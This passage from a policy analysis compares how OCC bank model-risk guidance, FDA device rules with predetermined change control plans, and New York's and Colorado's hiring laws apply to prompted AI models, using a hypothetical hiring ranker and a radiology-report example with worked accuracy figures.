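Falling within the guidance matters less than it used to. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that introduced the new guidance, confirms that supervisors will not criticize banks merely for not following it, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. The guidance is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Banks must choose their own controls for generative AI, and the agencies promised a request for information on the subject.

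The OCC partly filled the gap in November, when OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for bank examiners, using the federal government's new name for AI. The framework (OCC, 2026) suggests classifying a system's risk by its possible consequences, its power to act and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. It gives the example of a simple rule-based agent that can start payments, which may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

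Several parts of the framework deal directly with conditions that Firm B faces. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises them:

- A bank may adapt its checks to outputs that vary between runs and to outside models that change continuously.
- Data governance may cover prompts, outputs, logs and the numerical representations of text used in retrieval, as well as the data that the bank supplies.
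- Monitoring may look for rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as average performance.

By comparison, under the AI Act's definitions a system prompt does not fit any category of data. The OCC could be this flexible partly because the framework, as Morrison Foerster point out, creates no enforceable duties, so a bank that ignored the advice on prompts would not be in breach. Only one of the three agencies behind the April guidance issued the framework.

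### The FDA reviews the product and its planned changes

Medical software faces the strictest of these regimes, because the FDA must usually authorise it before anyone can sell it. Whether software counts as a medical device depends on its intended use, a concept close to "intended purpose" in the AI Act. The FDA judges intended use from labels, advertising, design and the circumstances of sale. Since 2021, its regulation has stated that a company does not intend a use merely because it knows that doctors use its device that way. The maker of a general assistant therefore does not become a device manufacturer just by knowing that doctors show it X-rays. A start-up does become one if it prompts the same model to read X-rays and sells the resulting product to hospitals for that purpose.

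Manufacturers bring many AI devices to market by showing that the devices are substantially equivalent to existing ones. The manufacturer of software that detects a collapsed lung tests it against a reference standard, the best available method of establishing whether a patient has the condition, such as the agreed reading of three radiologists. Suppose the test set has 100 X-rays with a collapsed lung and 900 without. If the software flags 92 of the first group and 45 of the second, its sensitivity is 92% and its specificity, the share of cases without the condition that it clears, is 95%.

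This works well for one condition and a yes-or-no answer. A general-purpose model prompted to write a whole radiology report may comment on dozens of conditions, each of which needs its own reference standard and enough test cases. Small error rates also add up. If the model checks for 40 conditions with a specificity of 99% for each, and its errors are independent, the chance that a healthy patient's report contains at least one false finding is

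$$1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 33\%.$$

Under the FDA's guidance on diagnostic tests, a manufacturer that lacks a reference standard reports how often its test agrees with another method, and does not call the result sensitivity or specificity. Firm B does the same in its instructions for use, where it reports its ranker's agreement with a panel.

#### Change plans approved in advance

The FDA normally requires a new submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In 2022, Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's guidance of December 2024, the plan has three parts:

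1. The manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make, such as retraining the software on images from a new brand of scanner.
2. It sets out the method, including the data, the tests and the results that the changed software must achieve.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission, as long as the software passes the tests. The AI Act also requires no new assessment for changes planned in the initial one, but the provider of a hiring tool writes and approves its own plan.

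Such a plan could cover edits to a prompt. The start-up might specify that it will reword instructions about the layout of the report, test each version on the same 2,000 cases and reject any that lowers sensitivity by more than one point. The model company's next model is harder to include, because the plan must describe specific changes. The start-up also cannot follow the protocol if the model company replaces the model before testing is finished. In practice, the start-up would need a contract that guarantees a fixed version, or to run an open model on its own machines.

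#### What the FDA and its advisers have said about generative AI

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, devoted its first meeting, in November 2024, to devices that use generative AI. In its briefing paper, the FDA raised two of Firm B's difficulties, limited knowledge of the training data and open-ended outputs that are hard to evaluate. The committee discussed risk management, evidence before authorisation and monitoring afterwards. In November 2025, it considered generative tools for mental health, including a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor would prescribe to treat depression.

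When the committee first met, the FDA had authorised roughly 1,000 devices that use AI, but none built on a large language model. A year later, it had still authorised no generative device for mental health. It may have authorised generative devices since, but the contrast shows how much more easily single-task software fits the FDA's authorisation process.

### Which approach copes best

The table compares the four regimes by what their main duties depend on.

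| Regime | Main object of the duties | Assumption that fits Firm A | Effect on a prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Outputs | The tool gives a score or ranking and stays the same between audits | Covered if the ranking carries enough weight; a prompt edit triggers no new audit |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Information and applicants' rights | Someone can identify the main factors behind an output | Covered, with gaps in knowledge about training data allowed |
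| Bank model guidance | The validation process | The model produces a numerical estimate from a design that the bank can assess | Excluded, with optional advice for examiners instead |
| FDA device rules | Tested performance and planned change | The device has a specific use and its manufacturer controls updates | Covered if sold for a medical use, but hard to authorise |

New York's audit works best for a prompted model, because anyone can count who reaches the shortlist without knowing how the model works. But the audit checks so little that Firm B could pass with a ranker that chose weak candidates from every group at equal rates. Employers can also avoid the law altogether by giving the ranking slightly less weight.

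The FDA's process gives much better evidence that a system works, and it is the only one of the four in which an official approves future changes before they happen. But the process would be far too expensive for every employer with a prompt template. If the FDA had to approve Firm B's ranker, Firm B would probably go back to reading CVs by hand, and applicants would face the recruiters' mistakes instead of the ranker's.

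New York could still copy the best part of the FDA's approach at little expense. It could require a fresh audit whenever an employer changes the model version or significantly edits the prompt, and let the audit use test data even if the old version has a long history. Firm B could run the same 1,000 applications through the new version in an afternoon. Its largest expense would probably be the independent auditor, so the city might let the firm do the interim checks itself and have the auditor review them once a year.
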